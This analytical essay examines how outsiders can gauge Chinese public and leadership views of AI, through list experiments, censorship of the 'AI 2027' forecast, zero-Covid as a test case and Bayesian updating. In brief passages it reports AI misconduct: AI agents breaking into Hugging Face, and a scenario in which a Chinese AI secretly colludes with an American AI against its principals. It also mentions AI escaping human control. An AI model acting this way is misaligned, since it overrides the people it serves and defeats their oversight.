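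A direct question to 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about 2 points at that level of support. A list experiment would need roughly 19,000 people in each group to be as precise. Having respondents report only a count protects them but adds a lot of noise, so with samples of ordinary size researchers could easily miss a gap of 5 points.

The method works only if people read the statements carefully and believe that giving only a count protects them. It fails for anyone who agrees with every statement, because answering "five" out of five reveals the sensitive view. People may also count less carefully when the list is longer.

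### What the experiments found about political support

Political scientists have reached conflicting results when using list experiments to measure support for the Chinese government. In 2019 Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg published a web-based study with four such experiments on common measures of support for the regime. For all four, support was 24.5 to 26.5 points higher when they asked directly than when they used the lists. The gap was largest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Online panels reach some of these groups most easily, so they may be recruiting the least candid respondents.

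Direct surveys routinely show support for the Party above 90%. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found support of between 50% and 70% in list experiments they published in *The China Quarterly*. They considered even this an upper limit, since some people might not trust the lists to protect them. They concluded that scholars should stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China.

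Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang disagreed, arguing that a longer list can lower people's counts for reasons other than fear, a problem known as artificial deflation. In an ordinary list experiment, only the treatment group has the longer list, so deflation makes support look lower than it is. Nicholson and Huang added a placebo statement to the control group's list so that both lists were equally long. With that correction, they found little evidence that people exaggerated their trust in the government.

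Even a little deflation can change the estimate a lot. In the earlier example, suppose the fifth line alone reduced people's average count by 0.15. Real support would then be 80%, not 65%, and the gap with the direct question would shrink from 25 points to 10, so most of the apparent dishonesty would be a product of the questionnaire.

The results may also conflict because the samples, years and statements differed. Someone could trust the central government without supporting the Party. The experiments are therefore a good reason to doubt figures above 90%, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how much to subtract from them.

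### Whether people hide their views on AI

No list experiment on Chinese attitudes to AI seems to have been published by early December 2026. Most AI questions may not need one. People have a reason to falsify a view only if they think someone with power over them might learn it and object. Someone who says they distrust chatbots is criticising a technology that the state promotes, but the state doesn't treat this as disloyalty. Chinese regulators have publicly warned that AI can spread rumours, and the Party's theory journal has published warnings that AI could threaten human survival.

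The results on jobs also suggest that people feel free to express some worries. Almost half of the Chinese respondents told S&P Global that they feared for their jobs, slightly more than in the United States. This doesn't prove that they answered honestly, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster offers, which would increase agreement with fearful statements as well as hopeful ones.

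Questions about the government's role are more sensitive. A respondent who says current safeguards are inadequate is criticising the state's regulators, and one who objects to the government's use of AI may be objecting to surveillance. Pollsters seem to recognise this, since the questions they left out in China were about political leaders and regulation. A list experiment would be most useful here. Researchers could also compare a neutral statement, such as "AI will make my work easier", with a political one, such as "I trust the government to keep AI safe", to see whether direct and indirect answers differ more for the political statement.

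Even if many Chinese respondents overstate their trust in AI, the Chinese public probably still trusts it more than the American public does. If respondents exaggerated their trust in AI as much as Robinson and Tannenberg found for political support, Edelman's figure would fall from 87% to about 61%, still nearly twice the American 32%. That correction is probably too large, since trust in AI is a less dangerous subject than support for the regime. Correcting for an unrepresentative sample would lower the figure further. The two corrections together could remove much of the gap, but would be unlikely to reverse it unless both were very large.

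### What people read before anyone polls them

A list experiment can reveal views that people hide, but not views they never formed because they lacked the information. The Chinese state influences which views people form, because it decides which foreign websites and chatbots they can use, and editors learn what they can safely publish.

A small example is the treatment of *AI 2027*, a foreign forecast published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In its scenario, AI begins to automate its own development and surpasses people by the end of 2027. China's government gathers the country's AI research around a fictional company, DeepCent, and Chinese spies steal an American model. In one version, China's AI betrays the people it works for by secretly making a deal with an American AI.

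Researchers who searched Chinese-language platforms in the first few days found nine articles, videos and discussions about the scenario. The most prominent was an article that appeared on both Sina Finance, a large financial website, and The Paper, a state-backed news outlet. It summarised the timeline in detail but removed every event involving China. It kept the frightening parts about AI itself, including that AI could replace some jobs in late 2026 and that by December 2027 humans might have only months left to control their own future. The article also quoted critics who considered the forecast unscientific.

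Other versions had similar cuts. A video on Bilibili, with Chinese subtitles, showed 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the authors. The excerpt covered forecasts and an "intelligence explosion" but ended before the sections on a race with China and on AI that pursues the wrong goals. A post on Tencent News treated the scenario as a thought experiment and removed its geopolitical context, but kept one line about China waking up in 2026. The post's writer joked that this had happened ahead of schedule.

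People could still find the missing parts. The original website opened in China without special software. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, a discussion with more than 155,000 views covered chip restrictions, the difficulty of controlling AI and what many users saw as the authors' hostility to China. A programming site carried a faithful summary, including the stolen model and Taiwan, under a title that called it science fiction, and the post had 24 views after two weeks.

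Nobody outside the platforms knows who made the cuts. A censor could have ordered them, but cautious writers and editors could just as easily have made them on their own. The researchers suggested watching for changes, since censors might block such forecasts more consistently if leaders came to see AGI as a national security matter. The lack of blocking in April 2025 is only weak evidence that leaders did not yet see it that way. Chinese censors usually care most about material that might lead to street protests, and a long English forecast with few Chinese readers was unlikely to do that.

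The cuts removed more of the scenario's politics than of its warnings about AI. If this was typical, the state doesn't hide every warning about AI, so total censorship can't explain the low levels of fear in Chinese polls. Chinese readers may learn that AI could threaten humanity while reading little about how a race between governments, including their own, might increase the threat. But nine items about one foreign scenario are a very small sample, and nobody measured readers' opinions before and after reading them.

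The products people use probably affect their opinions more than articles about the distant future do. S&P Global finds that DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao dominate the Chinese market, while ChatGPT leads in the United States. So when Edelman asks people in the two countries whether they trust AI, they are likely to have different products in mind. Many Chinese respondents will think of domestic products that have passed the government's content tests and that state media have presented as national achievements. Their answers could be sincere and still depend heavily on what the government lets them use and read.

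### How public opinion might reach leaders

Chinese leaders can find out what people think without foreign polls. Officials read reports on online discussion, complaints to government hotlines and citizens' petitions. Regulators also publish many draft rules for comment, as the internet regulator did with its rules on AI companions. Research institutes and official survey teams can ask questions that foreign companies cannot, and give the results to officials without publishing them.

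There is good evidence that this kind of pressure can affect local government. The political scientists Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to more than 2,000 Chinese county governments. They were more likely to respond when the writer threatened collective action or said he would complain to higher officials. But answering a request about welfare is much easier than changing national technology policy, and the officials who answered were far below the Politburo.

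Complaints about AI and jobs have already reached city officials. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan asked the authorities to limit Baidu's driverless taxis, which it accused of taking its drivers' work. The dispute drew wide attention online, and national leaders could easily have heard about it, but that doesn't show the dispute changed what they expected from AI.

The government's recent employment measures address a fear that also appears in polls, but public anxiety may not have prompted them. Officials had other reasons to act. Their own statistics showed high youth unemployment, and economists had warned about automation for years. To show that public opinion mattered, researchers would need an internal document that cites it, or a pattern in which cities with more complaints changed their policies first. No such evidence about AI seems to be public.

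Leaders also shape the opinions that surveys measure. When state media praise AI and people then tell a pollster that they trust it, leaders who read the poll are partly seeing the effect of their own message. Preference falsification makes this worse, because people who hide their views from pollsters also hide them from the government. Xi may have better surveys than foreigners do, but his officials also struggle to get frank answers, and they have careers to protect when they report the results.

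If public opinion influences AI policy, it most likely does so through fear about jobs. Drivers or clerks who lose their work at the same time have a shared grievance and a reason to protest, while a person who mildly distrusts chatbots can avoid them. Leaders could worry about such protests even if they expected AI to bring only better software and driverless taxis.

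## How well the evidence reveals the leaders' private beliefs

Pollsters can survey the Chinese public but not Xi Jinping, who almost never takes unscripted questions, and the Politburo publishes no minutes. Archives are unlikely to fill the gap soon. China's foreign ministry opened its papers from 1949 to 1965 to researchers in the 2000s, then withdrew most of them in the early 2010s.

The official record can miss a lot, as an accident in September 2025 showed. A live microphone caught Xi and Vladimir Putin chatting through interpreters on their way to a military parade in Beijing. Putin talked about replacing organs so that people could grow younger, and Xi answered that some predicted humans might live to 150 this century. Reuters later took down the footage after China's state broadcaster withdrew permission to use it. The exchange was small talk and has no bearing on what Xi expects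 from AI, but it showed that he had heard at least one bold forecast about technology and thought it worth repeating, which nobody could have learned from an official readout.

### Repetition, selection and access

Most of what outsiders can read comes from people who have already read Xi. On 24 July 2026, a week after his Shanghai speech, *Qiushi*'s website carried an article by Zhong Yan, possibly a pen name, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Zhong compares the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. The article's conclusions are less original. It repeats Xi's four questions to humanity and the four proposals in his speech, and its advice on AI agents closely follows the conference's Chair's Statement. Such an article adds very little evidence about Xi, as is also true when a province repeats a slogan.

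Editors also decide which of the leaders' remarks to publish. Xi's January remark about out-of-control technology eventually appeared in print, but outsiders don't know how many similar remarks remain unpublished.

Other sources have become harder to reach, though some of the reported restrictions are better established than others. One well-documented case is CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers. University libraries abroad passed on its notice that foreign subscribers would lose access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks from 1 April 2023. It is less clear how much access has since been restored. In March 2024 the government announced the end of the premier's annual press conference, where foreign reporters had been able to question a Chinese leader since the early 1990s. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, extends to documents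 and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase vague enough to make a Chinese engineer hesitate to discuss chips with a foreigner.

Two other reports depend on unnamed sources. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Wind, a Chinese financial data company, had cut some foreign clients off from company records, partly because American think tanks, including CSET, had used open Chinese sources to write about sensitive technology. In early 2025 the Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States. Both reports are plausible, but Beijing has not confirmed either. If the travel advice exists, it has not stopped everyone from taking part in American discussions of AI, since Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined an American senator's panel on the subject in April 2026.

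CSET's collection of military procurement requests shows that outsiders can still get some Chinese sources, but those sources may give a skewed picture. City plans, product launches and procurement notices are easy to find, and they nearly always present AI as a useful tool. Outsiders cannot read the confidential papers written for the leadership, where an adviser might speculate about machines that outthink people. China's reputation for practicality about AI could therefore come partly from which documents foreigners can read.

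### Mirror-imaging

When evidence is thin, analysts tend to assume that a foreign government reasons as their own would, an error called mirror-imaging. For example, on 19 September 1962 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, largely because the risk looked unreasonable to them, but the first missiles had already arrived.

Chan thinks Americans wrongly assume that China is racing toward AGI because they believe they are in a race themselves. He considers the United States the outlier, and thinks most of the world sees AI roughly as Beijing does, as a powerful technology that does not break with history. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, adds that fear of losing makes people select evidence that confirms that fear. On a trip to Washington, she asked how big a lead over China would be enough for America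 to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole country.

Outsiders can also exaggerate how much China differs from America. VandeHei contrasts an America obsessed with building superior AI with a China obsessed with control and adoption, and writes that China "doesn't get spooled up about white-collar job loss or humanity-ending rogue AI". But the Five-Year Plan addresses AI's effect on employment in several places. In September 2026, the month VandeHei was writing, China also published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Mint's *AI race*, the new version warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance over whether this could exceed human control. VandeHei may still be right that the Party worries most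 about threats to itself, but that wouldn't mean it has no worries about job loss or rogue AI.

Singapore's Straits Times published articles with each emphasis on consecutive days that September. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic. The next day, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart. The two articles don't conflict, because a government can prepare for one danger while worrying more about another.

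### A test case: the end of zero-Covid

One way to judge these methods is to test them on a past decision, such as China's exit from zero-Covid. In October 2022 Xi told the Party congress that China had kept to its "dynamic zero-Covid" policy without wavering. *People's Daily* had just published a series of commentaries defending it. On 10 November the Politburo Standing Committee endorsed the policy again, although the government shortened quarantine the next day. Then a fire killed ten people in a locked-down part of Ürümqi, protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

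Few specialists had expected China to reopen so soon. In late November 2022 economists at Goldman Sachs put the chance of reopening before April 2023 at 30%. They had good grounds for caution, because the government's actions as well as its slogans suggested that restrictions would stay. A government planning to let the virus spread would first have vaccinated the people most likely to die, but only about 40% of Chinese over 80 had received a booster. Cities were still paying for mass testing and quarantine centres. The best guide at the start of November was an unsourced rumour about a "reopening committee", which sent Hong Kong shares up sharply, though similar rumours had been wrong before.

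Analysts still disagree about why Xi gave way. The protests may have frightened him, local governments were running out of money, and the Omicron variant was already escaping control in Beijing and elsewhere. European officials said that on 1 December Xi told Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, that the protesters were mainly frustrated students and that Omicron was less deadly. That may have been his real reasoning or a dignified way to retreat.

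Outsiders got the timing wrong, and even after the decision they could not tell what belief was behind it. If the same is true of AI, Beijing could release the chips in Hong Kong or restrict open models within weeks, and analysts might argue for years about the motive. But this case was chosen because it surprised people, so it makes the usual methods look worse than they are. Official texts have been a good guide to ordinary AI policy, including the steady rise of AI Plus. They are least reliable before a sudden break with existing policy, which is what people who ask about Beijing and AGI most want to predict.

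### Four readings of the leadership

Chan thinks the leaders see AI as a general-purpose technology. His best argument is that AI Plus resembles the "Internet Plus" programme of 2015, and nobody "won" the internet. Those who made the most of it over many years gained the most. He also finds that Chinese experts rarely assume the first country to reach AGI would gain an insurmountable lead. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that once someone proves that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate notes that an early national AI "megaproject" had about $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small projects. When the industry ministry later listed AGI as a funding priority, it grouped AGI with the metaverse, and the projects were to build data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips.

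Yao's argument also leads to the strongest objection to Chan. A leader who expected AGI to transform the world, but was confident that China could catch up quickly, would act much like one who expected AI's effects to be closer to those of the internet. Both would let the Americans pay for the expensive experiments. Chan's evidence is therefore good for ruling out a sprint, but it does little to show which of these views China's leaders hold.

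Comparing AI to steam and electricity is also a bigger claim than it sounds. Xi has often said that China fell behind because it missed earlier industrial revolutions, and Chinese schoolchildren learn what foreign steamships did to the country in the Opium Wars. A Chinese leader who calls AI a general-purpose technology could mean that it decides which countries are strong. In Chan's own translation, even the *People's Daily* article he cites as evidence for a mundane meaning of "general AI" equates it with "strong AI" that can generalise and draw inferences in a human-like way.

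The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI is already a goal of the Chinese state. Its article describes frontier research and adoption as "inseparable pillars", since adoption brings money and public support while research brings independence from foreign technology. On this view, the use of AI in applications such as hospital chatbots doesn't prove that Beijing doesn't want AGI. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate cites a February 2025 article in *People's Daily* by Gao Wen, who had once lectured to the Politburo. Gao wrote that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI", and called AI a commanding height in competition between great powers. Hannas and Chang reach a similar position based on language, telling Kuo that China and the West are "talking the same endgame".

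Hardly anything could count against Jamestown's case. Its article says that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and finds a "tacit endorsement" in another speech that left the term out. If mentions of AGI and silence about it both support the theory, neither tests it much. Jamestown did make one prediction that outsiders can check, that the government would soon issue more prescriptive targets for computing power, agents and model capability. Chongqing has since set targets for computing power and the adoption of agents. But the Five-Year Plan has no target for model capability, which is the target a state pursuing AGI would need most. Hannas and Chang's evidence has a narrower problem, because scientists and officials can use the same word for the goal even if the Politburo doesn't share the scientists' expectations.

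A third possibility is that the leadership changed its mind during 2026. Qian thinks it has become harder to claim that Beijing sees AI only as a source of economic growth. The year's warnings also became more specific, from Xi's "technology out of control" in January to *Qiushi*'s "intelligence explosion" in November. Officials merely repeating an old formula would not have needed to add new ideas.

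Yet the most authoritative text of the autumn was one of the least novel. In October the Party leadership and the State Council issued 19 measures on new industries and technology. According to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, the measures create no detailed new regulation. They call for wider use of AI alongside systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same formula Xi had used in April 2025. Beijing's complaint about "fearmongering" also suggests little change in outlook, since Mint attributes it to a belief that calls to slow AI are attempts to hold China back. After the Hugging Face break-in, editors had plenty of reason to write about rogue AI whatever Xi thought. The leaders have probably become more concerned about accidents, but there is much less evidence that they changed their minds about how powerful AI will be,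 or how soon.

Finally, there may be no single Chinese view of AI. In ChinaTalk's debate, the sceptic wins on government policy, but the debate also ends with a complaint that the question "assumes a monolith where none exists". DeepSeek's founder wants AGI, while Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that the most powerful AI is still far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories describe AGI research as part of AI Plus. One policy can therefore serve people with very different expectations.

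"There are many views" is a fair description of the industry but a weaker one of the leadership. China's political system exists largely to turn the decisions of a few people into everyone's policy, as it did in December 2022, and somebody decided to leave 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. The claim is also compatible with almost any event. It seems quite plausible that the leaders themselves haven't settled the matter, since Xi can approve an adoption target for 2030 without having decided what he expects AI to do in 2035.

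### An illustrative update

Analysts who read the same documents often disagree because they attach different weights to them. Bayes' rule makes the weights explicit. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that China's leaders expect AI to overturn the balance of power within years. For each observation they then need two numbers: *a*, the chance of seeing it if the leaders do expect this, and *b*, the chance of seeing it if they don't. If *p* is the probability before the observation, the new probability is:

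*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Official texts focus on applications. Assume this would be likely in either case, but more so if the leaders expected nothing dramatic, with *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.9. The sum is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.72), or about 14%. The other two steps work in the same way:

| Observation | *a*: if they expect it | *b*: if they don't | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 20% |
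| Texts focus on applications | 0.6 | 0.9 | 14% |
| The state has not centralised computing power | 0.4 | 0.95 | 7% |
| A public warning about loss of control | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12% |

The first two observations lower the probability by about two-thirds, and the warning nearly doubles what remains. But nobody has measured any of these inputs. Each is a judgement, and reasonable people could choose others:

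| Change to the calculation | Final probability |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Start at 5% | 3% |
| Start at 50% | 36% |
| Believers would probably not centralise either (*a* = 0.8, not 0.4) | 22% |
| The warning was likely anyway (*b* = 0.5, not 0.3) | 8% |
| Texts and computing policy share a cause (*a* = 0.6 for computing) | 17% |
| Count four warnings as independent | 53% |

The fourth row gives the result for a reader who thinks that leaders expecting an upheaval would still leave the data centres alone, perhaps because the companies run them better than a ministry would. This change alone brings the result back to slightly above the starting point.

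The next row reflects that a warning about AI can also serve other purposes. ChinaTalk's believer argues that nobody who doubted AI's power would fear it as an existential threat, which is a reason to keep *b* low. But Zhong Yan's July article also blames America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety, and cites the Hugging Face break-in as proof. A government with modest expectations of AI could find such an article useful for criticizing America.

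The last two rows are about whether the observations are independent. The basic calculation multiplies them together, which is correct only if each one adds separate information. The application-focused texts and the scattered computing power may both follow from a single decision to put adoption first. If so, anyone who has read the texts should be less surprised that the computing power is scattered, and this second observation should move the estimate less.

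Treating related texts as independent evidence causes a larger error with the warnings. Suppose someone counts Xi's remarks in January and July, the September framework and the *Qiushi* article as four independent observations, each twice as likely if the leaders expect an upheaval as if they don't. The estimated probability that they expect one then rises from 7% to 53%. But the drafters of such texts borrow from one another and respond to the same events, so four warnings provide far less than four times as much evidence as one. Sceptics can make the same mistake by counting every city's AI plan as separate evidence.

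The result also depends on which observations are included. Adding Beijing's reluctance to import Nvidia's H200 chips, with *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.8, would lower the basic result from 12% to 5%. The hypothesis is also narrow, since a leader who expects AI to overturn the balance of power in 2045 counts as a "no", although he would hardly think of AI as ordinary software.

### Whether Beijing "woke up" in 2026

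*AI 2027* makes a prediction about Beijing that is unusually easy to check, because it describes what the government would do. In its account of mid-2026, titled "China Wakes Up", the general secretary has long preferred manufacturing to software. Hawks in the Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he starts to nationalise AI research. Companies have to share what they know at once, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by the fictional DeepCent. The government builds a guarded development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station on the east coast. The collective already uses nearly half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

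Some of the background in *AI 2027* was accurate. It put DeepCent about six months behind the leading American company, and in September 2026 VandeHei reported that most experts he consulted put the real gap at about six months. It correctly predicted that chips would be scarce and that companies would get some through smuggling. The taste for manufacturing it gave Xi also appears in the real Five-Year Plan.

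By December 2026 there was no public sign of the awakening. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance still ran their own data centres, competed with one another, and were not known to have merged their research teams. The Five-Year Plan tightened central control over data-centre building, but mainly to curb local waste. As a contributor to DigiChina's forum points out, the plan also encourages firms to use public cloud services such as those of Alibaba and Huawei. By one state-backed estimate, about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing had moved to the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. The policy gives the big technology companies more customers, which would be odd if the government were preparing to nationalise them.

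The early stages of such a zone could be secret, but a zone that received most of the country's new chips would be very hard to hide. The forecast described one plausible path and did not claim that every date would hold, but it was wrong about the actions that mattered most. The warning published in *Qiushi* is not enough to show that Beijing "woke up" in the sense the forecast described.

### What would separate the readings

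Another speech about human control would add little, because all four readings allow for one. Some other events would be more informative:

| If this happened | It would favour |
|---|---|
| The state took over company clusters, or reserved most new chips for one or two laboratories | AGI as a state goal, or a recent change of mind |
| A national plan set a date for what models must be able to do | AGI as a state goal |
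| Regulators began testing models that companies use only internally | A change of mind about loss of control |
| The Party prepared a system of income and taxes for a country with far fewer jobs | An expectation of upheaval |
| Adoption still came first after chips became plentiful and a Chinese model led the world | AI as a general-purpose technology |
| Ministries gave conflicting orders about the same model and the Party let this continue for months | No single view |

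In early 2025, ChinaTalk suggested a version of the first test, in which a sudden concentration of resources and a change in official tone could together signal a new policy. The fifth test would assess Chan's reading most fairly because it rules out scarcity as an explanation, but it could take a decade.

Open models may provide an earlier test, since the Asia Society warns that support for open release may be less durable than Chinese laboratories believe. Suppose the Ministry of Commerce dropped its plan to license open releases automatically and refused a licence for a model that was very good at breaking into computers. Officials might fear the model, or they might want to keep valuable technology in China. To judge which, analysts should check whether regulators also stopped the company from selling the model to Chinese customers. A wish to protect Chinese technology from foreigners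 could not explain that restriction, which would also sacrifice some of the adoption the government wants.
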